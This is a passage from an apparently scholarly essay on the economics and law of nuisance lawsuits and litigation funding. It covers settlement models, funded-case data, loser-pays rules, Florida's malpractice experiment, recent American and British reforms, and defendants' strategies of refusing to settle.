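The two models give different results because they explain trials differently. In Daughety and Reinganum's model, cases go to trial because one side has private information, and a large enough loan removes the plaintiff's reason to prove that the injury is serious. A loan can't do that in Spier and Prescott's model, where neither side has private information and the funder only makes the risk of a trial easier to bear. For the small advances that most injured people receive, both models predict fewer settlements, at least when the plaintiff is the one with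 private information in Daughety and Reinganum's model.

Neither model deals with nuisance suits, since both assume that the plaintiff's threat to go to trial is credible. Daughety and Reinganum justify this assumption by pointing out that a client on contingency pays nothing for a trial, but that is not enough to make the threat credible if the lawyer can quit.

### Cheaper loans for lawyers

In Landeo and Nikitin's model, some claims may be worthless, and the lawyer decides whether to file. The lawyer has to borrow to pursue the case, and the defendant can't observe how badly the plaintiff was hurt. Landeo and Nikitin study what happens when lawyers are very short of money and the interest rate falls.

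Interest rates affect which injured people can find a lawyer. A lawyer on a one-third fee who was certain to win would need an award of $291,000 to cover $97,000 of costs. If the lawyer borrowed the whole $97,000 for two years, the award would have to be about $352,000 at 10 per cent interest and about $419,000 at 20 per cent. In a survey of malpractice lawyers that Landeo and Nikitin cite, only about 1 per cent would accept a case with damages below $50,000, even with a 95 per cent chance of success.

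Cheaper loans therefore help some genuine victims in the model, but lawyers also file more claims for people with little or no injury. The defendant responds by offering less, and more cases go to trial. Bone's grocery-shop example suggests why false claims increase along with genuine ones. The shopkeeper was indifferent between paying and refusing when 60 per cent of suits were genuine. If cheaper credit brings in three more genuine suits, lawyers can file two more false ones before she would do better to refuse everyone.

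Defendants in the model also take more care to avoid accidents, because being sued costs them more. Landeo and Nikitin conclude that cheaper loans can make society worse off if few additional victims get to court and defendants were already spending too much on precautions. How often both conditions hold is an empirical question.

### Does a funder's money show that a claim is good?

Funders say they have a strong incentive to avoid bad cases, since they get nothing when a plaintiff loses. Avraham and Wickelgren would use this incentive by letting courts see the funding contract. A funder that needs a 10 per cent return on a one-year advance of $10,000 must charge about 22 per cent if the plaintiff has a 90 per cent chance of winning, but 120 per cent if the chance is 50 per cent. A court could therefore treat a low rate as evidence that someone with money at stake believes in the claim.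 Faking that confidence would be expensive, because a funder that charged 22 per cent on a claim with a 50 per cent chance would get back only about $6,100 on average, unless the low rate itself swayed the court. Avraham and Wickelgren also expect funders to cut their rates to make their clients' claims look stronger.

The proposal relies heavily on the interest rate to show how likely the plaintiff is to lose. Avraham and Wickelgren themselves say that today's high rates mostly produce profit and do not reflect a high risk of losing. Funders also spend little on checking small claims and often rely on the plaintiff's lawyer, according to RAND research that Daughety and Reinganum quote.

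Funders reject many applicants. One company accepted only 10 per cent of applications over two years. Another, Oasis Legal Finance, told applicants that it looked for serious injuries, clear liability, a defendant with insurance or other means to pay, and a lawyer on contingency. Some of these tests bear on merit, but all help predict whether the defendant will pay. A funder that expected the target in the running example to pay $180 could reasonably spend $25 on the claim, even though the claim has only a 1 per cent chance of winning.

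Opponents in Congress doubt that funders are selective. Representative Kevin Hern said frivolous suits were out of control "largely because of these third-party funders", according to Ripon Advance's *Tillis bill takes on ‘predatory’ third-party litigation funding* (2025). R Street's *Litigation Funding* describes two of the cases behind such complaints. In a $31 million scheme, a New York funder, Adrian Alexander, recruited poor and often homeless people to pretend they had fallen in potholes. In the other case, a former employee of the law firm AkinMears alleged that the firm borrowed heavily, advertised for clients on television, used those clients to borrow more, and hired other lawyers to settle the claims for whatever they could get.

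Alexander's scheme proves that outside money can support false claims, but it was a fraud and isn't evidence of how common such claims are. The AkinMears allegations describe a more general weakness in funding law firms. An investor with $6.6 million in one commercial case will probably examine it carefully. But a lender whose loan is secured by thousands of claims cares about their average value, and both the lender and the defendant can miss the weak ones.

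### The evidence on funded cases

Daughety and Reinganum knew of only one study with systematic data on funded cases, by David Abrams and Daniel Chen, who obtained records from a large Australian company that funded commercial and insolvency cases. Those cases don't involve injured people who need rent money, so the data are of little use for judging the effect of consumer advances.

Ray's *Third-Party Funding of Patent Litigation* uses 79,541 records on American patent suits from 2000 to 2021. Researchers at the company Unified Patents had searched company filings, patent assignments, press releases and court disclosures for signs that someone other than the patent's owner had a financial interest in a suit. They found funding mainly among companies that make no products and sue over patents they have bought, whose economics differ from those of other plaintiffs.

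From 2015 to 2021, about 90 of the 358 patent suits filed in an average month had outside funding. The funded share reached almost half in April 2014 but was 11 per cent in November 2021, the last month of the data. In the Eastern District of Texas, 46 per cent of suits over the whole period had funding, the highest share among the ten busiest courts.

Funding and patent litigation grew together, and Ray acknowledges that the data can't show whether one caused the other. Investors may have followed a profitable kind of lawsuit that was growing anyway. A 2011 law also stopped patent owners from suing many unrelated companies in one case, which increased the number of suits independently of funding. The count of funded suits is a minimum because parties rarely have to reveal their backers, and it doesn't measure whether the claims had merit.

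The best figures on the size of the American commercial market come from funders' anonymous reports to Westfleet Advisors, which helps clients find funding. According to the ABA Journal's *BigLaw's share of litigation funding dropped in 2025*, 39 funders committed $2.8 billion to 346 new deals that year, or about $8 million per deal. Commitments were 23% higher than in 2024, according to Risk & Insurance's *Litigation Finance Capital Commitments Rebound 23% After Two-Year Contraction*. These figures leave out consumer advances and, at least in the previous year's survey, funders that specialize in mass injury claims.

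Critics often quote much larger sums. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents businesses and campaigns against funding, describes a global market of about $39 billion. Westfleet used to publish the total that American funders had under management ($16.1 billion in 2024) but stopped because people confused it with annual spending. Readers can learn little about nuisance suits from either total. At $8 million a deal, commercial funders don't pick out $1,000 claims one by one, though a law firm could use their money to collect thousands of them.

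### American law in late 2026

The United States still had no general federal rule requiring litigants to disclose outside funding. The judges, lawyers and professors who advise on federal civil procedure had discussed one for years. Hemenway (2026) reports in *Senator Grassley Adds to Fight for Federal TPLF Disclosure* that they worried about writing a single rule for a fast-changing industry and cases as different as patent disputes and mass injury claims. Senator Chuck Grassley urged them in October to act. He was also sponsoring a bill to require disclosure in class actions, multidistrict litigation and other large cases.

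Another bill, H.R. 2675, would make litigants disclose foreign funding and would ban foreign governments from financing suits. A House committee approved it in November 2025, but the full House had still not voted on it a year later. This bill is more clearly connected to empty threats than most, because a hostile government might pay for a trial that no investor would.

Senator Thom Tillis proposed a special tax on funders' profits in May 2025. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still pressing the Treasury Secretary about funders' ability to avoid tax in September 2026, according to its *Comments on Third-Party Litigation Funding* (2026). A tax on profits, like a cap on lawyers' fees, would make a nuisance settlement less profitable but not necessarily unprofitable.

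The states moved faster. On June 22, 2026, North Carolina became the first to ban outside investment in lawsuits. Bloomberg Law's *North Carolina Enacts Ban on Third-Party Litigation Investment* (2026) lists the exceptions, which include contingency fees, insurers' duties to defend their customers, and support from nonprofits. The ban may keep some expensive claims, both weak and sound, out of court. It does little to stop the plaintiff in the running example, who needs only $25 to file and can still hire a lawyer on contingency.

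At least 11 other states have milder restrictions, according to Baker Donelson's *North Carolina Is the First and Only State (So Far) to Ban*. Tennessee now requires that funding contracts be disclosed to the court and the defendant within 14 days of filing, and forbids funders to control a case, according to the Institute for Legal Reform, the Chamber's campaign arm. CLM, an association of claims managers, reports that Ohio requires both consumer and commercial funders to register. New York's law on consumer advances, which took effect in June 2026, requires registration and plain contracts, but *NY Consumer Litigation Funding Act* (Fuchs, 2026) notes that the law doesn't address whether defendants may see the contracts.

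Tennessee's ban on funders controlling lawsuits fits Daughety and Reinganum's finding that the plaintiff should decide whether to settle. Disclosure of funding has less predictable effects. A defendant who learns that the plaintiff can afford a long lawsuit may settle a sound claim sooner, but may also pay more to settle a weak one.

### Britain after PACCAR

A 2023 Supreme Court ruling left British litigation funders unsure whether their contracts were enforceable. In a case brought by the truck maker PACCAR, the court held that a contract giving a funder a percentage of the damages can count as a "damages-based agreement", a type of contingency fee. Such agreements are unenforceable unless they meet regulations that few funders had thought applied to their contracts. The law also forbids them in competition claims brought on behalf of everyone who has not opted out. Legal Futures' *Second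 time lucky as government agrees to reverse PACCAR* cites research that found only three new collective actions were brought at the competition tribunal in 2025, mainly because of the ruling's effect on funding.

Funders can reduce the risk by taking a multiple of the money they put in instead of a percentage of the recovery, according to Akin's *UK Government Omits PACCAR Fix From 2026 King’s Speech* (2026). This can make a case harder to settle. For example, a funder might spend £1 million on a claim with an even chance of winning £10 million, leaving aside the loser's liability for costs. If the funder takes 30 per cent of any recovery, the client should accept a settlement of £5 million, because the percentage is the same at settlement and at trial. If the funder takes three times its outlay, the client owes £3 million after a win or a settlement but nothing after a loss. A trial is then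 worth £3.5 million to the client on average, so the client should refuse any settlement below £6.5 million. The debt makes a trial more attractive in the same way as a small consumer advance does.

The Civil Justice Council, which advises the government, recommended in June 2025 that Parliament reverse the ruling retrospectively and regulate funders lightly. That December, the government agreed to legislate, but not retrospectively, according to Mayer Brown (2026). It left the measure out of its legislative programme in May 2026. In September, a justice minister repeated the promise without giving a date, according to *Still no timescale on litigation funding reform, minister admits* (Rose, 2026).

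By November, campaigners were pressing for laws on both litigation funding and "no win, no fee" advertising. Hilborne (2026), in *Campaign for ‘no win, no fee’ ban points finger at funding too*, describes homeowners in Burnley who signed up with the law firm SSB Law to sue over faulty wall insulation. The firm collapsed, the insurance that should have covered failed claims did not pay out, and the defendants' lawyers pursued the homeowners for up to £70,000.

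## Making the loser pay

The Burnley homeowners owed their opponents money because England makes the loser of a lawsuit pay the winner's legal costs. American reformers have often proposed this rule to stop frivolous suits. In Rosenberg and Shavell's model, it prevents nuisance suits, provided the plaintiff can pay the defendant's costs.

### Why resisting becomes free

Under the American rule, the defendant in the running example pays the $180 demand to avoid spending $200 on a defence. Under the English rule, a plaintiff who withdraws counts as the loser and must reimburse the $200. Resisting then costs the defendant nothing, so the defendant refuses any demand, however small. The plaintiff can foresee this and doesn't file.

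The plaintiff could also press on to trial. A plaintiff who wins now recovers the cost of the trial on top of the award, while one who loses pays for both sides. Rosenberg and Shavell conclude that a plaintiff is willing to go to trial when

*pw* ≥ (1 − *p*)(*a* + *b*).

The claim in the running example has an expected award of $10. Its expected cost is $297 when the loser pays, compared with $100 under the American rule.

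The English rule makes some plaintiffs more willing to sue. A trial costs the plaintiff (1 − *p*)(*a* + *b*) on average under the English rule and *a* under the American rule, and the two are equal when

*p* = *b*/(*a* + *b*).

With the running example's costs, this threshold is a two-thirds chance of winning. Below it, the English rule discourages plaintiffs. Someone with an even chance of winning $250 would gain $25 on average from a trial under the American rule but lose $25 under the English rule. Above the threshold, the English rule encourages plaintiffs. Someone with a 90 per cent chance of winning $100 would lose $10 on average under the American rule but gain $60 under the English rule.

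The rule also changes what the claims in Rosenberg and Shavell's examples settle for.

| Claim | Settlement under the American rule | Settlement under the English rule |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (1% chance of $1,000) | $200 | Nothing |
| Sound but small (70% chance of $300) | $200 | $300 |
| Sound and large enough (70% chance of $1,000) | $900 | $1,000 |

Under the English rule, the defendant would expect to lose $525 by fighting the $300 claim, counting both sides' costs, and so pays the claim in full.

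Rosenberg and Shavell's trial condition needs a correction, though. It assumes that the plaintiff can withdraw for nothing, but in their own model a plaintiff who withdraws after the defendant has prepared a defence owes the $200. Take a claim with a 15 per cent chance of winning $1,000. A trial would cost the plaintiff $105 on average, which fails their test but is better than owing $200. The plaintiff would therefore go to trial, and the defendant should pay up to $195 to settle. With these costs, the English rule reduces the settlement to zero only when the chance of winning is below about 8 per cent, well above the running claim's 1 per cent.

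### More spending and fewer settlements

Rosenberg and Shavell warned against taking their result as a recommendation, partly because the English rule might lead to more litigation. One reason is that each side hopes the other will pay its lawyers. If both sides give the plaintiff a 90 per cent chance of winning, an extra dollar spent on its own lawyers costs the plaintiff 10 cents on average and the defendant 90 cents. Katz's survey of the research, *Indemnity of Legal Fees* (1998), reports his earlier estimate that switching to the English rule would raise spending per case by about 125 per cent.

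The rule can also prevent a settlement when both sides are optimistic. Suppose the plaintiff in a $1,000 case expects to win 65 per cent of the time, the defendant expects to lose only 40 per cent of the time, and costs are the same as in the running example. Under the American rule the plaintiff would take $550 and the defendant would pay up to $600, so they settle. Under the English rule the plaintiff wants at least $545 and the defendant will pay at most $520, so they don't. Fear of a large loss, however, encourages settlement. In a 1988 laboratory test that Katz describes, pairs of students settled more often when the loser had to pay all the costs, but the test gave them no reason to disagree about their chances.

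Katz argued in 1990 that the English rule may do little about claims that only the plaintiff knows to be false, and Bone's example of a grocery shop shows why. A customer with a genuine claim, who wins 80 per cent of the time, would net $36,000 from a trial under the English rule, up from $30,000, because Mary would usually pay both sides' costs. If false claims are rare enough for Mary to settle with everyone, she must now offer $36,000, so John also collects $6,000 more for his false claim. If she refuses to settle, he can drop the suit before either side has spent its $10,000 on a trial, and he owes her very little.

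### A plaintiff with nothing to collect

Everything above assumes that the defendant can collect the $200. The next step extends Rosenberg and Shavell's model and is not in their paper. Let *L* be the most that anyone can collect from a losing plaintiff. A defendant who resists then spends *b* and recovers only *L*, so for any *L* up to *b* the nuisance value is

*b* − *L*,

or the sum at stake, if that is smaller. The plaintiff files whenever *f* < *b* − *L*.

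| Most that can be collected (*L*) | Nuisance value | Plaintiff's profit after the $25 filing cost |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $200 | $175 |
| $50 | $150 | $125 |
| $100 | $100 | $75 |
| $175 | $25 | $0 |
| $200 | $0 | No suit |

A plaintiff with no assets pays the defendant nothing after a loss, even under the English rule, and so can demand just as much as under the American rule. This is one form of what Shavell calls the judgment-proof problem. The English rule may even help such a plaintiff, who recovers trial costs after a win.

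A rich plaintiff may not have to repay the whole $200 either. Winners of British patent cases generally recover about half to two-thirds of what they spent (Helmers, Lefouili and colleagues, 2020, *The Effect of Fee Shifting on Litigation*). At those rates, the defendant in the running example would still be $67 to $100 out of pocket after a successful defence. The plaintiff could demand that much and still profit after paying $25 to file.

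### Finding someone who can pay

When the plaintiff can't pay, the English rule works only if somebody else pays or the money is set aside beforehand. A court can order security for costs, which requires the plaintiff to deposit money or provide a guarantee before the case continues. The deposit raises *L*. In the running example, $175 is enough to remove any profit from filing.

A court has to order the plaintiff to deposit security for costs before the defendant has spent much. If applying for the order costs the defendant $40 and the plaintiff then abandons the case without depositing anything, the defendant can't recover the $40, so the plaintiff can still demand up to $40 at the start. English courts can require security from a company that looks unable to pay, but not from an individual just because that person is poor, so a person with nothing to lose is the hardest kind of plaintiff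 to stop this way.

English courts can also order an outsider who paid for a case to cover the winner's costs. In *Arkin v Borchard Lines* (2005), a funder paid for a claimant's expert evidence and a large disclosure exercise, and the claim failed. As Kingsley Napley's *Changing landscape for litigation funders* (2020) explains, the Court of Appeal limited the funder's liability to the amount it had invested. Lawyers call this limit the Arkin cap.

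The cap greatly benefits funders of nuisance suits because these suits need so little money. If a funder paid $25 to file the running claim for a penniless plaintiff, it would owe at most $25 if the claim failed, so the target would still pay up to $175 to end the suit. Without the cap, the funder would owe the full $200, and the target could defend itself at no net cost.

Judges have since become less willing to apply the cap. In 2016 the Court of Appeal still limited the funders' liability in *Excalibur* to the amount they had put in, although it approved a more generous measure of the winners' costs. In *Burnden v Fielding* (2019), a judge applied the cap only after asking whether it was just in the circumstances. White & Case's *Not a binding rule* reports that on 25 February 2020 the Court of Appeal confirmed in *ChapelGate v Money* that a commercial funder can't rely on the cap automatically.

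ChapelGate funded a lawsuit by a man who accused a company's administrators of selling its property too cheaply and accused a creditor of conspiring against him. The trial judge rejected all his claims and found the accusations of dishonesty unfounded. According to Casemine's *Chapelgate Credit Opportunity Master Fund Ltd v. Money & Ors*, ChapelGate first required the claimant to insure against losing. It later dropped that requirement and reduced its own commitment, but kept its share of any profit. The courts made ChapelGate pay all of the winners' costs from the date of the funding agreement, because it would have gained the most from a win.

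Smiley (2020), in *Unlimited risk*, expected capped liability to become rare but thought this would have little effect on the funding market, since judges had been moving away from caps for years. That seems right for large commercial cases, where a funder studies the claim and can price the risk. The change matters more for claims that cost little to fund, because the old cap left their funders with almost no risk.

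The third possible payer is an insurer. After-the-event insurance, which a litigant buys once a dispute has begun, pays the winner's costs if the insured side loses. If the plaintiff in the running example had such a policy, every target would resist, the plaintiff would withdraw, and the insurer would pay $200 each time. No insurer that understood the claim would sell the policy for less than $200, and at that price the plaintiff would not buy it. The insurance deters nuisance suits only because insurers refuse to cover weak claims. An insured plaintiff has no more to fear from losing than a penniless one. If the insurer refuses to pay, as happened in Burnley, the winner has to pursue the plaintiff.

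### Punishing only the worst claims

The American approach has long been to shift costs only in bad cases. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who files a court paper vouches that it has a proper basis, and judges can penalise those whose papers lack one. Rosenberg and Shavell noted in 1985 that one reason judges are reluctant to use the rule is that a plaintiff can almost always find some arguable basis for a suit. Since 1993, a party accused of breaking the rule has also had 21 days to withdraw the challenged paper without penalty, so a plaintiff who always meant to withdraw loses nothing by using that period.

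It also matters who receives the penalty. Katz, citing a 1993 article by Polinsky and Rubinfeld on sanctions for frivolous suits, says that the most efficient policies separate what one side pays from what the other side gets. A court could, for example, fine the plaintiff and keep the money. That makes sense as a general way to adjust both sides' incentives, but it works badly against the suit in the running example. If the plaintiff must pay a $200 fine to the court, the target still loses $200 by resisting and still prefers to pay $180. If the $200 went to the target instead, every target would refuse. The plaintiff pays the fine only when a target refuses, so the fine would make the scheme unprofitable once about 41 per cent of targets refused, compared with 86 per cent when there is no fine.

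Bebchuk and Chang proposed linking the payment to the margin of victory, so that a side recovers its costs only if it wins overwhelmingly. They reasoned that someone who loses badly probably knew beforehand that the case was weak, while someone who loses narrowly probably believed in it. In their model, a well-designed rule of this kind encourages sound suits and discourages frivolous ones better than either the English or the American rule. Katz thinks such a rule is easier to justify than general loser-pays, though he expects litigants in doubtful cases to spend more to influence the margin.

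A nuisance suit usually has no margin to measure, because the plaintiff settles or withdraws before a court has looked at the merits. The rule would have to treat a withdrawal as a heavy defeat, which would punish honest plaintiffs who drop a claim after learning it is weaker than they thought.

One-way rules make a losing defendant pay the plaintiff's costs, but don't make a losing plaintiff pay the defendant's. American statutes use them widely for civil rights, consumer and antitrust claims. In the running example, a one-way rule leaves the nuisance value at $200, since the defendant still pays for the defence. But it gives the person with a 70 per cent chance of winning $300 a credible threat, because a trial would now bring an average gain of $135 instead of a loss of $40. The English rule is in practice also one-way when the plaintiff has no assets, because a winning defendant can't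 collect costs.

The evidence on one-way rules is thin. Katz describes a study of a 1976 federal statute for constitutional claims, which found more trials and a lower success rate for plaintiffs but little sign of additional lawsuits. Lavisky (2017), in *Existing Tools to Curb Runaway Attorney Fee Awards*, complained that a generous one-way rule for Florida insurance disputes led lawyers to sue over matters they could easily have resolved informally. He was writing for lawyers who wanted to resist such awards, and he gave examples of tactics but no count of suits. Florida repealed the rule in 2023.

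England exempts most injury claimants from the English rule. Since April 2013, injury claimants who lose have not normally had to pay the defendant's costs, unless the court strikes out the claim or finds them fundamentally dishonest. In the model, this sets *L* at zero for these claims, so their nuisance value returns to the full cost of a defence.

### Florida's experiment

Florida applied the English rule to medical malpractice claims from 1980 to 1985. The law's original backers, including the state medical association, supported its repeal after plaintiffs won several expensive and well-publicised cases. In one, a doctor faced a bill of several million dollars for the plaintiff's lawyers. The law excused insolvent losers from paying, so suing became no riskier for the plaintiffs with the least to lose.

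Edward Snyder and James Hughes compared insurers' records of claims under the English and American rules in a 1990 article. They then studied awards and settlements in *Litigation and Settlement under the English and American Rules* (Hughes and Snyder 1995). Helland and Yoon repeated the analysis with a larger set of Florida claims in *Estimating Effects of English Rule on Litigation Outcomes* (2014).

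| | American rule | English rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claims dropped, according to Snyder and Hughes | 43.5% | 53.9% |
| Claims dropped, according to Helland and Yoon (similar sample) | 57.7% | 49.6% |
| Trials won by plaintiffs, according to Hughes and Snyder | 11.4% | 21.6% |
| Trials won by plaintiffs, according to Helland and Yoon | 17.1% | 25.2% |
| Average award after a win, according to Hughes and Snyder (1980 dollars) | $215,828 | $321,346 |
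| Median award at trial, according to Helland and Yoon (2011 dollars) | $225,071 | $334,639 to $685,172 |

The last figure is a range because the English rule changes which cases reach trial. In Helland and Yoon's data, 26 per cent of the claims that plaintiffs did not drop went to trial under the English rule, compared with 21 per cent under the American rule. Because nobody can tell which trials were the additional ones, Helland and Yoon calculated the median twice, first as if those trials had produced all the largest awards and then as if they had produced all the smallest. Even by the lower estimate, the median award was almost 50 per cent higher under the English rule. The effect on the average award remained uncertain.

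The two teams disagree about whether the English rule led plaintiffs to drop more claims, but either result fits the theory, since people with weak claims might file and then drop them, or might never file at all. Both teams found that plaintiffs succeeded more often at trial under the English rule, which is more informative. Plaintiffs also seem to have known whom the rule favoured. Helland and Yoon found a burst of filings in August and September 1985, just before the American rule returned, and took it as a sign that some plaintiffs were hurrying to file under the English rule.

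Defendants did not clearly save money under the loser-pays rule. Snyder and Hughes estimated that they spent $13,214 more on a case that went to trial and $7,632 more on one that settled, in 1980 dollars. Helland and Yoon found no conclusive increase in spending.

The Florida results suggest that the average claim became stronger. They are weaker evidence about nuisance suits, because malpractice claims are expensive to bring and lawyers had already turned many weak ones away. Hughes and Snyder also accepted that higher legal costs might simply have deterred people with small injuries, which would have raised awards without reducing the number of worthless claims.

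### A cap in England and a looser test in America

In 2010 the smaller of England's two courts for intellectual property cases capped the costs a winner could recover at £50,000, which also limited what a losing plaintiff could owe. Helmers and colleagues collected more than 2,000 case files from 2007 to 2013 and compared that court with the High Court, which had no such cap. After the change, the number of patent cases rose and smaller plaintiffs won less often, as one would expect if lower liability attracts weaker claims. But the new claims were not necessarily nuisance suits. Some may have come from small companies that had an even chance of winning but could not risk a larger bill.

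American judges can award legal fees to the winner of a patent suit in "exceptional cases". Until 2014 the winner had to prove either serious misconduct or a baseless claim brought in bad faith. The Supreme Court abandoned that test in *Octane Fitness*, finding that it made awards nearly impossible, according to the law firm Finnegan. Requests for fees rose by 60 per cent after the ruling, according to the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon. In nearly two years judges decided 206 requests and granted about a third, by Finnegan's count. They most often made awards against plaintiffs who had filed weak suits, according to Sterne Kessler's *5 Things We've Learned in 5 Years Since Octane Fitness* (2022).

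Some of these awards punished the behaviour that Rosenberg and Shavell modelled. IPWatchdog's *Working Out with Octane Fitness* (2018) describes a patent owner who filed nearly 500 suits against small companies and settled most of them for much less than a motion to dismiss would have cost. Whenever a defendant contested the merits, the owner dropped the case. The court awarded fees to deter such suits. Arnold & Porter (2015) found that several courts treated seeking nuisance settlements as a reason to call a case exceptional, and looked for signs such as identical complaints against many defendants. Practice varied, and judges in the Eastern District of Texas made no awards in the period the firm examined.

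If judges award fees only some of the time, most of the nuisance value remains. If the target in the running example had a one-in-three chance of recovering the $200, resisting would still cost about $133 on average. Most targets would have a smaller chance, because the defendants who ask for fees are those with the best grounds. Judges granted a third of 206 requests over two years, or about 35 a year. Ray's data imply about 4,300 patent suits a year between 2015 and 2021, so judges made fewer than one award for every hundred suits if they kept to that pace. A defendant must also win before asking for fees, and may be unable to collect them if the company that sued owns nothing but the patent.

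Lawyers quoted in Sterne Kessler's *Fee Awards Loom Large In Patent Law 3 Years After Octane* (2022) said that companies that own patents but make no products had become more careful. One of them, Lionel Lavenue, said new requirements for drafting complaints were partly responsible. *Trends in Attorney Fees and Sanctions Decisions in 2020 Q4* (Lavenue, Cassady and colleagues, 2021) reports that the number of patent suits fell after 2014 while requests for fees became more frequent. But within weeks of *Octane Fitness*, the Supreme Court's decision in *Alice* also made many software patents easier to invalidate, and no one has cleanly separated the effects of the two rulings. Filings can also rise for reasons unrelated to nuisance suits. They grew by more than 20 per cent in 2024, largely because of disputes over design patents and generic drugs, according to Lex Machina (2025).

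### Who stays out of court

The main objection to the English rule is that it deters people with sound claims. For the plaintiff with a 70 per cent chance of winning $1,000 and trial costs of $250, the rule raises the average gain from a trial from $450 to $565, but it also raises the loss after a defeat from $250 to $450. If these amounts were a few hundred times larger, the increase could turn a setback into the loss of a house. A large company can ignore the risk and benefit from the higher average gain, and someone with no assets has little more to lose than before. People with modest savings are the most likely to decide not to sue.

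The rule also discourages suits that test an unsettled point of law. Such suits are often unlikely to succeed, but the court's answer is useful to many people besides the plaintiff.

Defenders of the rule reply that it is unfair to leave the winner of a case out of pocket, whether that is an injured plaintiff or a defendant. In Florida, plaintiffs with strong claims did well. Helland and Yoon put the average settlement at $321,401 under the English rule, against at most $268,186 for comparable cases under the American rule. But Katz considers it unclear whether the rule would help people with small but sound claims get compensation, because it makes each case more expensive to fight.

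Insurance answers part of the objection. A $200 deposit would stop the worthless claim in the running example, but it would also stop someone who has a 70 per cent chance of winning $300 and can't raise $200. An insurer would expect to lose only $60 by covering that person's liability for the defendant's costs, and could sell the policy for a little more if it could tell this claim from the worthless one. For a claim this small, telling them apart would probably cost the insurer more than $60.

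## Refusing to settle

Under the American rule, resisting the $180 demand in the running example costs the target $200. The target could avoid both costs if everyone who might sue expected a refusal. But that expectation is hard to create, because once a suit arrives, paying the demand is $20 cheaper than fighting it.

### The one-off defendant

Suppose a shopkeeper announces that she never settles. A plaintiff files anyway, spends $25 and demands $180. A defence would still cost her more than that, so if she cares only about money, she pays. The plaintiff can work this out before filing. Her threat to refuse fails for the same reason as a plaintiff's threat to take a worthless claim to trial, which is that carrying it out would cost more than backing down.

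Sichelman explains that a policy of refusing to settle works only if the defendant can make it irrevocable or will gain enough from it in other cases. Someone who faces one lawsuit in a lifetime can usually do neither. Sichelman compares this defendant to a driver who pays a $50 traffic ticket, deserved or not, because contesting it would cost $150.

The plaintiff can also make refusal more expensive by asking for less. Refusing on principle costs the shopkeeper $20 more than settling when the demand is $180, but $150 more when the demand is $50.

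### The defendant who expects more suits

A reputation for toughness, which Rosenberg and Shavell mentioned, may be worth the cost to a defendant who expects many suits. Miceli (1993) studied the same problem in *Optimal deterrence of nuisance suits by repeat defendants*. Suppose 100 people are each thinking of suing a company over a claim like the one in the running example. If the company refuses to settle, it spends $200 on each person who sues anyway and nothing on the rest.

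| Demand | Cost of paying all 100 | Suits that refusal must deter to be cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| $180 | $18,000 | More than 10 |
| $100 | $10,000 | More than 50 |
| $50 | $5,000 | More than 75 |

Refusal looks better still if news of easy settlements would attract more claimants.

A plaintiff acting alone can tolerate refusals from up to 86 per cent of targets, but a contingency lawyer can tolerate them from only up to 58 per cent. A defendant with a moderately firm reputation for refusing to settle may therefore deter contingency lawyers but not people who sue on their own.

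A reputation for refusing to settle can also fail if everyone knows how many suits the company will face. If the number is ten, the company has no reason to fight the tenth, since there is nobody left to deter. Fighting the ninth then can't deter the tenth plaintiff, so the company pays the ninth as well, and so on back to the first. Rasmusen, writing about plaintiffs' reputations, points to a 1982 model by Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson that avoids this. If others see even a small chance that someone is irrational and will always fight, a rational person can gain by behaving the same way. The problem also depends on the company knowing which lawsuit will be its last, and in practice few companies do.

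A trial can also deter later plaintiffs by teaching them about their own claims. Bernhardt and Lee (2014) model a defendant who tries the first case for this purpose. Suppose each plaintiff has an even chance of winning $1,000, a trial costs each side $400, and cases settle for the expected award of $500. If the defendant wins the first trial, the other plaintiffs' chances fall to 10 per cent and they drop their claims. If it loses, their chances rise to 90 per cent and they settle for $900. The defendant therefore pays each later plaintiff $450 on average, $50 less than if it had settled the first case. The first trial costs it $400 more than settling on average, so going to trial saves money overall if more than eight other plaintiffs are waiting.

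### The lawyer with the opposite reputation

The plaintiff's side can also build a reputation, which is one of the six explanations for nuisance settlements that Bebchuk and Klement list. Farmer and Pecorino (1998), in *A reputation for being a nuisance*, study frivolous suits as a repeated game. In the running example, a contingency lawyer who wants to be known for going to trial might meet a company that wants to be known for refusing to settle.

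A trial costs the company $210 on average, which is $30 more than paying the $180 demand. The company therefore comes out ahead if every six trials avert more than one later demand for the same amount. The lawyer expects to lose about $97 by trying the case instead of dropping it, and earns $60 from each target who pays. To break even, the lawyer needs each trial to persuade about 1.6 later targets to pay when they would otherwise have refused.

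The company therefore spends less than the lawyer to maintain its reputation, but the lawyer's reputation may influence more opponents. A lawyer who sues hundreds of small businesses once each can use a reputation from the early suits to put pressure on hundreds of later targets. Each business is sued only once, so it has no later suit to deter by refusing to settle.

### Sharing the cost of a defence

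A defendant can also make its refusal to settle believable by lowering the cost of its defence. In Rosenberg and Shavell's example of 1,000 related suits, shared preparation cuts the defence cost from $200 to $70 a suit, so the company would rather fight than pay $180 to settle.

A plaintiff who spends $25 to file and settles for $70 can still make $45. But a contingency lawyer's one-third share would be about $23, less than the filing cost. Pooling the defence therefore deters contingency lawyers before it deters plaintiffs who act alone.

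If preparation shared across all the suits costs $20,000 and separate work on each costs $50, a company needs at least 154 suits before fighting is cheaper than paying $180 each, and more than 800 before the lawyer loses interest. Separate defendants could share the preparation, although each would prefer that the others paid for it.

Saving money on the defence is also risky. Rasmusen describes a case in which a policeman's wife sued New York City after her husband shot her, arguing that the city should have tested its officers for mental disorders. She called 15 witnesses, the city called none, and she won. The judge upheld the verdict but criticised the city for its thin defence. Rasmusen advises that even a frivolous claim often deserves an expensive defence.

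### Paying for the defence in advance

In *The Dogs of War*, Wainwright (2009) considers companies that pay their lawyers before any dispute arises. An annual retainer or a salaried legal department makes further legal work free until the lawyers run out of time. If the target in the running example has already bought $200 of legal work, resisting adds no cost, so the nuisance value is zero.

A defendant who prepays lawyers $200 to avoid a single $180 demand loses $20. But plaintiffs who stay away don't use up the retainer, so the same $200 can deter ten of them as easily as one, as long as they don't all sue at once and the lawyers have little else to do.

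A prepaid defence also reduces settlements for sound claims. In Wainwright's model, the parties settle halfway between the least the plaintiff would accept and the most the defendant would pay. For the claim with a 70 per cent chance of winning $1,000, where a trial costs the plaintiff $250, those limits are $450 and $900, so it settles for $675. If the defendant has already paid for the defence, the upper limit falls to $700 and the settlement to $575. Wainwright worries that people who pay less for the harm they do will engage in risky activities too often, though they may take more or less care.

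Threateners can use the same method. Wainwright's title comes from a property developer who had negotiated at length with a Canadian town over harm it had allegedly done to his company. His lawyers were on retainer, so he thought he might as well use them and ordered them to act. The town soon returned with a reasonable offer.

### An insurer that would not negotiate

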